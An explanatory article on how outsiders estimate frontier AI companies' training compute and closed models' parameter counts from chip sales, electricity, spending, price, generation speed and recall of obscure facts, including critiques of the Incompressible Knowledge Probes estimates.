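Chips, data centres and electricity bills are harder to hide than a training run. Researchers can use them to estimate how much computing power a company has, and therefore the most it could have used to train one model.

Chip sales figures give a total for the whole industry. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes a database of AI chip sales drawn from financial reports and company disclosures. Because chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI converts them into the equivalent number of H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Shipments grew 65 percent from the previous quarter, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

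Most of these chips do not train the leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Outsiders can use electricity to estimate a single company's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,453 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and other equipment. A site with 150 megawatts for its computers could therefore run about 103,000 H100s. If the site used Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, the same electricity would support about 1.8 times as much computing power, so an outsider needs to know which chips the site uses as well as how much power it draws.

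OpenAI has disclosed that it was using 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, with an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the company's new chips each year followed Nvidia's sales for that year, and converted the last figure into 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, it also made an estimate from the company's reported cloud spending and got 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when electricity gave 384,000 and spending gave 506,000.

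Anthropic's compute is harder to estimate because the company uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. It may have paid less for its chips or added most of them late in the year. Epoch AI gave the memo's figure a wider margin of error because a company's estimate of its rival may be unreliable.

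Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. If Anthropic had used the whole campus for one 90-day training run at 40 percent utilisation, it could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Assuming that each of those models used the whole campus for such a run would overestimate its training compute at least fourteenfold.

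### What total spending hides

Spending figures became much better in late 2026, when Anthropic had to file its accounts with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. The company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You used figures like these in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026) to calculate that compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

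An analyst can convert spending into a number of chips by dividing it by the price of using one chip. Anthropic was spending at an estimated rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.95 for an hour of H100-equivalent computing, or about $17,100 for a year. Dividing the annual spending by the annual price gives about 209,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 145,000 to 298,000 that reflects uncertainty in both figures.

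Compute prices can vary a lot between contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes about half of Anthropic's $10 billion third-quarter compute spending to short-term contracts, which usually cost more per hour. If they cost twice as much as long-term ones, the $10 billion bought only as much computing as $7.5 billion would have at long-term prices. Rijo also reports $895.4 billion in compute commitments, but these are promises to pay in future years, so they don't help estimate the compute used for existing models.

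Over longer periods, spending tends to grow more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more work for each dollar. OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.4. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, its electrical capacity grew 3.2-fold and its computing power grew 4.5-fold by Epoch AI's estimate. The mismatch in dates explains some of the difference, but an estimate of compute growth based on spending alone would still have been far too low.

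Knowing a company's total compute exactly would not be enough to determine the size of a training run, because the company also uses its chips to answer customers' requests, test ideas, generate training data and train models it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute for serving users and $5 billion on compute for research and development. The second figure is slightly uncertain because press reports described $1 billion of research compute as a cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two.

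Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released, cost about $500 million, or 9.6 percent of the research and development spending. In its later study, it made the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before selling shares. Final runs took 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about its video model Hailuo 02, and it falls to 12.2 percent without the Hailuo models.

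These are shares of spending. The final runs' shares of FLOP could be higher, because experiments tend to waste more chip time through failed jobs, debugging and gaps between tests. Three companies are also too few to give a reliable rule for the rest of the industry. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025. Applying the three percentages to that figure would give between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion for the final runs of all its models together.

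The same problem affects growth rates. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 40 percent of its compute budget on serving users. Suppose a company starts from the same split and its budget grows fourfold in a year, while the share for users rises to 70 percent. Its spending on research and development then only doubles. If the final training run's share of that spending falls from 20 to 10 percent because the company is running more experiments, the company spends the same amount on its final run as the year before. An outsider who saw only the fourfold growth might attribute a capability gain to scaling when it did not come from a bigger final run.

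### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is one of the few recent closed models for which outsiders have useful evidence about the hardware. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and used satellite images and another analyst's estimate to judge the number of chips. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $130 million to $1.2 billion, with a middle value of about $390 million.

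Epoch AI used these figures only to estimate cost, but they can also be used to estimate compute. Assuming 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, the low values give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high values give 5.6 × 10²⁶. The middle value is about 2.6 × 10²⁶, roughly 13 times the usual figure for GPT-4. OpenAI is unlikely to have had both the smallest plausible cluster and the shortest plausible run, so the true value probably lies well inside the range, unless utilisation was unusual or OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic.

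No comparable evidence about hardware exists for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Each full generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but gives no figure.

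Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training. The factor of ten comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

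OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because experiments on a large model are slow and expensive and OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic in coding. This is plausible, but Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI may also have preferred a smaller model because it costs less to run. The conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute is better supported than any one explanation for it.

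Over the same period, OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though its final training run was smaller. An analyst estimating the final run's compute from spending would have wrongly concluded that it had increased.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without disclosing its training compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

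### How reinforcement learning complicates the count

Estimates of training compute could safely ignore post-training when it was 1 percent of the total, but that changed quickly. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 10 percent in four months and match it in eight. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI could only narrow the extra training to between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used to train the models they were built on.

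Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. The model has to write long answers before the developer can reward the good ones, and writing them one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. In its study of the three companies, Epoch AI gives a utilisation for reinforcement learning of 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. This inconsistency suggests that outsiders know little about the actual figure.

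Suppose the invented company uses its 100,000 H100s for 60 days of pretraining at 40 percent utilisation and 30 days of reinforcement learning at 5 percent. Pretraining takes 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 1.3 × 10²⁵. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for a third of the chip time but only 6 percent of the arithmetic. An outsider who assumed 40 percent utilisation for all 90 days would overestimate the total by about 40 percent. If reinforcement learning had taken most of the time, the error would be several times larger.

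Counting operations also gets harder when a model trains on answers it wrote. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of practice answers, and its developer trains it on a quarter of them. Generation takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP and training takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, applied only to the tokens used for training, would miss more than half of the total.

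It is also unclear which computation counts as part of a model's training. A developer may use a large model to write practice material for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to create the larger one. In its database, Epoch includes the compute for the pretrained model a developer started from, but records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Two honest companies could therefore publish very different figures for the same training process.

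Models with the same total training compute can differ in capability because, as Epoch AI points out, reasoning training and pretraining turn compute into capability at different rates. For example, a model that splits 10²⁶ FLOP evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning could score much higher than one that uses almost all of it for pretraining. Compute estimates for recent models should therefore give a separate range for each stage, even if the range for reinforcement learning covers a factor of ten or more.

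## Estimating model size from price and speed

Even a good estimate of training compute doesn't show how many parameters a model has, because a developer can use the same compute to train a large model or to train a smaller one on more text. Users of a closed model can see its speed and price, which both depend partly on its size.

### The memory limit on speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The chips hold the parameters in memory and, for every new token, have to read all the active ones. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it limits the speed:

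tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chips can read each second. A parameter stored in 8 bits takes up one byte, and one stored in 16 bits takes up two.

Eight H100 chips, which commonly share one server, can together read about 27 terabytes a second from memory. If a model running on them writes 100 tokens a second, the chips can read at most 0.27 terabytes per token. At 8 bits per parameter, that allows about 270 billion active parameters.

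Generation speed gives only an upper limit on a model's size, because a company can run a small model slowly to save money. The fastest measured speed is therefore the most informative. Using short prompts at quiet times of day helps, as does starting the timer at the first token, which excludes time spent in a queue.

### How far the limit moves

The outsider usually knows the speed but not the equipment. The table shows the limit at 100 tokens a second under other assumptions.

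| Assumptions | Maximum active parameters |
|---|---|
| 8 H100s, 8-bit | 270 billion |
| The same, at 75% of peak bandwidth | 200 billion |
| 8 H100s, 16-bit | 130 billion |
| 8 H100s, 4-bit | 540 billion |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit | 540 billion |
| 8 of Nvidia's newer B200s, 8-bit | 640 billion |
| 8 H100s, 8-bit, with speculative decoding that doubles the speed | 540 billion |
| 8 H100s, 16-bit, at 75% of peak bandwidth | 100 billion |
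| 16 H100s, 4-bit, with the same speculative decoding | 2.1 trillion |

The highest limit is about 21 times the lowest. The 75 percent figure is the share of an H100's rated bandwidth that *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes is achievable in practice. The paper presents a mathematical model of serving costs that Ege Erdil built at Epoch AI.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chips read the large model's parameters once for several tokens. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80 percent chance of acceptance, a pass yields about three tokens on average. The speedup is smaller because drafting takes time. Erdil estimates that, at the same cost per token, speculative decoding makes Meta's Llama 3 70B 66 percent faster and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast.

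The number of chips is the hardest assumption to check. Erdil's most efficient arrangements range from 7 H100s for Llama 3 70B to 100 for GPT-4, based on an outside report of GPT-4's design. With 54 chips, the limit in the first row would be 1.8 trillion parameters.

A company can't keep gaining speed by adding chips, though. The chips have to combine their results several times in every layer of the network, which takes longer the more chips there are. Allowing for this, Erdil derives a rule of thumb that a dense model's time per token grows with the square root of its number of parameters. Google's measurements for its PaLM models fit this rule well. The shortest times were 4 milliseconds per token for the version with 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion.

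An outsider can use the rule in reverse to estimate size from speed. If a provider runs an 8-billion-parameter model at 400 tokens a second, a dense model that runs at 100 on similar equipment should have about 16 times as many parameters, or 128 billion. But this squares any error in the speed. If speculative decoding had doubled the second model's speed without the outsider knowing, the correct estimate would be 512 billion.

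OpenAI's fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how price and speed could easily give misleading size estimates. According to *The AI price collapse has only just begun*, an article by the investor N47, the mode runs up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, with no change in intelligence. The square-root rule would put the fast version at about one-sixth the size of the standard one, while a simple price comparison would put it at twice the size.

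### Batches and mixtures of experts

Companies process requests in batches. The chips read each parameter once and use it for every request in the batch that needs it, which greatly lowers the cost of a token. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, an H100 can handle a batch of about 300 requests before arithmetic takes longer than reading. Beyond that, larger batches slow every answer. In the first row of the table, a speed of 100 tokens a second would allow only about 135 billion active parameters with a batch of 600, instead of 270 billion. Long prompts also slow answers, because the chips have to read stored information about each user's text as well as the parameters.

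In a mixture of experts, the memory limit applies to active parameters, so a fast model can have a far larger total. When the chips handle one request at a time, they don't read the experts (the separate parts of the network) that the current token doesn't use. In a batch, different requests need different experts. If each token uses one expert in every s, and all are equally likely to be chosen, the share of experts that the chips read for a batch of b requests is

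1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

With s = 32, a single request uses about 3 percent of the experts, 32 requests together use 64 percent, and 100 use 96 percent. In ordinary service, the chips therefore read almost the whole model at every step, so its total size affects the speed. The company can offset this by spreading the experts over more chips.

Erdil's results for two open-weight models show why speed is a poor guide to total size. Llama 3 70B, a dense model, reaches 107 tokens a second on 7 chips. DeepSeek-V3 reaches 116 tokens a second on 54 chips, even though it has nearly ten times as many parameters in total (671 billion, of which 37 billion are active).

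### From cost to list price

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of the chips divided by the number of tokens they produce in an hour. In Erdil's setup for Llama 3.1 405B, eight H100s rented at $2 an hour each serve 58 requests at once, each at 61 tokens a second. The chips produce about 12.7 million tokens an hour for $16, or roughly $1.26 per million.

Cost per token is not proportional to either active or total parameters. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens, not much less than the Llama model, although DeepSeek-V3 has fewer than a tenth as many active parameters and more total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 also runs nearly twice as fast in this comparison, which raises its cost.

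A closed developer publishes a list price, which also depends on how busy its chips are and how much profit it wants:

list price = cost at full load / (load × (1 − margin))

Load is the share of the chips' capacity that customers use. Margin is the share of the price left after the cost of serving the model. Suppose the list price is $10 per million tokens. With a margin of 80 percent and a load of 50 percent, serving a million tokens would cost $1 at full load. With a margin of 20 percent and a load of 80 percent, it would cost $6.40. The same price is therefore consistent with costs that differ more than sixfold, even if the hardware is known.

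Discounts add more uncertainty because many customers pay less than the list price. One discount is for caching, in which the provider saves its work on a prompt that a customer sends repeatedly. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, from the makers of a weekly price index, reports that caching saves 66 percent on average but only about one in five products offers it. Output tokens also cost 3.74 times as much as input tokens on average, so a comparison of two models has to use the same kind of token.

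Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price fairly close to its cost. In the same index, open models are priced 81 percent below closed ones on equivalent platforms. If the whole gap came from closed models' higher margins, using open models to convert prices into sizes would make size estimates for closed models about five times too large. Some of the gap probably reflects size, but prices alone aren't enough to tell how much.

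### What OpenAI's prices revealed

GPT-3 is a useful test of whether price indicates model size because its parameter count, 175 billion, was public. Epoch AI lists its price as $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 in September 2022. A size estimate proportional to price would have fallen by two-thirds over that period, even though the model's size had not changed.

OpenAI later charged the same $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, which Erdil estimates had 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The business school IMD notes that OpenAI's first frontier reasoning model also started at $60. A new model's price depends partly on what customers will pay for something they can't get elsewhere.

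Combining price with speed gives a better estimate. Erdil (2024) used both in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* to estimate the sizes of two closed models, including GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for the latest version of GPT-4o as of December 2024. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second, while GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply H200 chips, rented at $3 an hour, could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4. With an allowance for markup, the best fit was a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion total parameters for GPT-4o. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

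Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a very efficient company might barely break even running the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Anthropic probably charged a substantial markup, so Sonnet was probably much smaller. It also kept most of its speed with very long prompts. Erdil guessed that it had around 400 billion parameters.

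The conclusion that both models were smaller than GPT-4 is more convincing than either size estimate. Erdil's calculation used scaled-down versions of GPT-4, which presumably kept its proportion of active parameters, but OpenAI could have used a design that activates a smaller share of parameters for each token. By Erdil's later calculation, DeepSeek-V3 can run at GPT-4o's speed for about a ninth of GPT-4o's price, yet it has more than three times as many parameters as Erdil estimated for GPT-4o. An error range of a factor of two is therefore too narrow for a closed model whose design is unknown. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the error of such estimates at a factor of two or more. Li's method, which tests models on obscure facts, has an error of about a factor of three in either direction, but its estimates follow total parameters more closely than active ones.

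Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Two months later, OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o. If cost were proportional to size and OpenAI's margins on the two models were equal, GPT-4.5 would have had about 3 trillion parameters. Either assumption could be wrong, and OpenAI may have set a high price to limit demand for a model that used scarce chips. But the inference that GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o is sound, because evidence about its hardware also pointed to a very large training run.

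In August 2026, OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. These cuts to existing models don't support inferences about their size. Luna's fivefold price cut, for example, is no evidence that it has a fifth as many parameters. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* attributes the industry's cuts to competition from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and by September Fortune (2026) was describing tokens as increasingly like a commodity. OpenAI may also have found cheaper ways to run the models.

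Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to size. Epoch AI expects that a compute shortage would make the most capable models more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller ones.

The most reliable comparison is between models that one company sells at the same time, since they probably run on similar chips with similar software. Todd's estimate of Claude Mythos's size from its price uses this kind of comparison. Even so, Anthropic may have charged a higher margin on Mythos, which had no close rival.

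### The falling price of a fixed capability

Researchers can also use prices to measure how quickly the cost of reaching a given score falls. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at an average of $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4, which has only 14 billion parameters, scored 53 percent at $0.12. The price had fallen more than 300-fold in 21 months.

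In the study that includes these figures, Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score on these questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and various score levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The study used prices per token, which can overstate the rate of progress because a reasoning model may be cheap per token but generate many more tokens.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on the benchmark. Among the models that offered the best performance for their cost between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) also used the cost of running the benchmark and found a 13-fold annual fall across five benchmarks,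 with 7-fold to 10-fold for games and puzzles and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price initially falls 75-fold a year, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until others catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An average rate therefore depends heavily on how many new, difficult score levels a study includes.

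Studies of the whole market find much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 prices for 3,208 models to estimate that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved in a year. The posted prices of the same models fell by only about 10 percent, so most of the improvement came from new models that offered more for the money. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Models in each tier also improved over time, so the price of a fixed capability probably fell faster than token prices did.

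Zhu's result is sensitive to how the benchmarks measure quality. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the annual rate by two-thirds, because the adjustment depends on the gaps between the models as well as their order.

### Why cheaper is not the same as scaled up

Measuring a gain from scaling requires holding methods fixed, but these studies hold capability fixed instead. Phi 4's low price is evidence that developers learned to get more from a small model. It doesn't show how much better GPT-4 would have been with ten times the training compute.

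Better methods explain only part of the fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate that part by using open-weight models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and dividing the price decline by the improvement in chip performance per dollar. They attribute the remaining decline, about 3-fold a year, to algorithmic progress.

Even this 3-fold rate applies to running models, and the rate for training them could be quite different. Suppose a developer makes a new model a quarter the size of its old one and trains it on eight times as much text. The new model takes twice as much training compute. If it gets the same score, each answer costs about a quarter as much, although the methods haven't improved. Erdil thinks developers trained smaller models on more text after GPT-4 because serving users had become a large expense. Erdil also suspects that they used large models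 to teach small ones, in which case a small model's price doesn't reflect the compute used to train the large one.

Price data offers some evidence of how much frontier progress came from spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of running GPQA Diamond fixed, scores improved about half as fast. The other half of the progress was associated with higher spending, but they could not separate the spending on larger models from the spending on longer answers. Higher spending mattered considerably less on the mathematics and coding benchmarks.

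## Estimating model size from what a model remembers

Researchers have begun to estimate a model's size from what it can recall without looking anything up, because recall, unlike price and speed, doesn't depend on the model's chips or its seller's margin. In 2024, researchers used a more direct method to recover one internal dimension of some commercial models from detailed outputs returned by the providers' interfaces, but the providers then restricted those outputs. Recall tests need only the text that any customer can get.

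### Why facts need parameters

A model can often work out the answer to an arithmetic problem using a method it has learned, but it can't work out the year a small museum opened. Li calculates that someone who knows only that an institution dates from between 1500 and 2025 lacks about 9 bits of information about the year, because there are about 500 possible years and 2⁹ is 512. Better training methods don't change that number, so a model that recalls more such facts needs more room to store them.

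Researchers have measured how much information a model can store per parameter by training small models on artificial data whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies of up to 20 million people, with randomly chosen birth dates, universities and employers. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different method on hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and got about 3.6 bits per parameter.

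A model's recall therefore sets a minimum size:

parameters ≥ bits of facts recalled / bits stored per parameter

A model that stored a trillion bits of facts would need at least 500 billion parameters if each could hold 2 bits, or about 280 billion if each could hold 3.6.

Nobody can count every fact in a model, though, and the tester can learn almost nothing about a model's size by applying this formula alone to a test of practical length. If 1,400 correct answers carried 9 bits each, a model could store them all in about 6,300 parameters. The tester has to treat the questions as a sample of everything the model has absorbed, and use models of known size to estimate the size that a given score implies.

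Estimating a model's size from what it remembers assumes that developers train on broadly similar data, which can be badly wrong. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the reduction was only 1.3-fold. A developer that filters its data well, or repeats the useful parts, could therefore get much better recall from a model of the same size.

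### Obscure questions in seven tiers

Li published the Incompressible Knowledge Probes in April 2026 and later revised them. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A language model wrote most of the easy questions. The hard ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer science researchers. Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing strength. A question belongs in tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. None of the six models could answer the questions in tier 7.

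The table compares the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Tier | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | The composer of the Enigma Variations | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | The year Hunan Normal University was founded | 51% | 99% |
| 4 | The year the journal *Cancer* first appeared | 26% | 96% |
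| 5 | The year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded | 3% | 95% |
| 6 | The year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded | 1% | 67% |
| 7 | The country that contains Tadekho Hill | 1% | 20% |

A model's score is the average of its seven percentages. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the best-fitting line is

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points. The fit has an R² of 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores. To estimate an unknown size, the tester turns the formula around:

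N = 10^((score − 24.2) / 15.9)

Llama 3.1 8B scores 39.2, which gives 8.8 billion parameters, close to the true figure. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6, which gives 4.7 trillion.

Li checked the method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of the predictions were within a factor of three. The 90 percent interval is a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, which gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. This range is probably too narrow, because the largest model in the calibration has 1.6 trillion parameters and the fitted line has to be extrapolated well beyond that.

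The calibration also leaves out models that refused unusually often or whose post-training had damaged their recall. A tester can see that a closed model refuses often, but cannot tell how much post-training affected its recall. Li's fit to a wider set of 100 open-weight models has an R² of 0.81. Some errors on models of known size are large. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score implies 1.5 trillion.

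For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), so a recall estimate is an estimate of total size. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which a model with 32 experts used only 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token but lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity.

### What refusals do to the estimate

The test gives no credit for "I don't know", even if the model could have produced the answer under a different prompt. Because the size estimate grows exponentially with the score, losing 8 points divides the estimate by 10^(8/15.9), or about 3.2, which is as large as the method's margin of error.

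Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 405B that the company Nous Research trained further, shows the effect on a model of known size. It has 405 billion parameters, but its score implies 22 billion. In tier 5, it answered about 7 percent of the questions correctly, gave almost no wrong answers and declined to answer the rest.

Anthropic's Claude Opus models show the probable effect of a developer making successive releases more cautious. The figures are for the models without extended reasoning, and the last column is approximate because some answers earn half credit.

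| Model | Score | Estimated size | Tier 5 correct | Tier 5 wrong | Tier 5 declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1 | 892 billion | 72% | 9% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5 | 1.3 trillion | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6 | 538 billion | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 236 billion | 41% | 4% | 55% |

In the table, the estimated size of Opus 4.8 is less than a fifth of that of Opus 4.6. Li attributes the fall to refusals, which is a better explanation than Anthropic having shrunk the model that much. But it isn't proven, because a smaller model that had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge would also decline to answer more often.

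The best evidence for Li's explanation comes from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1, which Li tested with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning can't add facts to a model's parameters, so both tests should give about the same size estimate. Without reasoning, the model declined to answer roughly three-quarters of the tier 5 questions, and its score implied 101 billion parameters. With reasoning, it declined less than a quarter, and the estimate rose to 847 billion. Across 30 such pairs of results, reasoning raised the score by only 2.3 points on average, so an eightfold change in the estimate is unusual.

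A test of shared mistakes leaves open the possibility that model size really changed. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to rare questions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56 percent of the questions that both got wrong, as one would expect if they share a pretrained model. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both got 15 questions wrong but never gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that Anthropic pretrained a new model, possibly of a different size. But the test can miss that two models are related. Nvidia built its Nemotron 70B from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the two gave the same wrong answer to only 8 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

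One remedy for refusals is to subtract points for wrong answers, so that guessing no longer gives a model an advantage over declining to answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion parameters to 1.2 trillion, and the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, falls from 2.2 trillion to the same 1.2 trillion. The penalty also slightly improves the fit, to an R² of 0.93. Li prefers no penalty because omitting it leaves nothing for the analyst to adjust. That is a reasonable choice for a published standard, but the fourfold gap between these two models then comes entirely from the scoring rule.

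### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that circulated widely. Benjamin and Lawrence then reproduced the analysis in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026) and found two problems that changed the estimate.

The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on the hard tiers fell below zero. Li's code replaced these negative scores with zero, although the paper said it did not. This floor raised the small models' totals and flattened the calibration line, so each additional point corresponded to a larger increase in size. Without the floor, the average score fell from about 5 to −39 for models with fewer than a billion parameters, but only from 57 to 51 for models with more than 500 billion.

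Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the researcher questions were about someone who shared a name with another well-cited researcher. Other questions had answer keys that were out of date or accepted only one of several valid answers. Without the floor and the flagged questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, and the 90 percent interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7.

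Li's revision dropped the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant, and removed 89 questions, producing the current figure of 4.7 trillion. Analysts have thus obtained estimates of 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion from largely the same answers. Benjamin and Lawrence warn against treating their own figure as GPT-5.5's true size and consider it a sign of how unreliable the estimates are. Their objections apply mainly to the sizes of the top closed models. They confirmed that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of size and that total parameters matter more than active ones, though they think the R² comparison exaggerates the difference.

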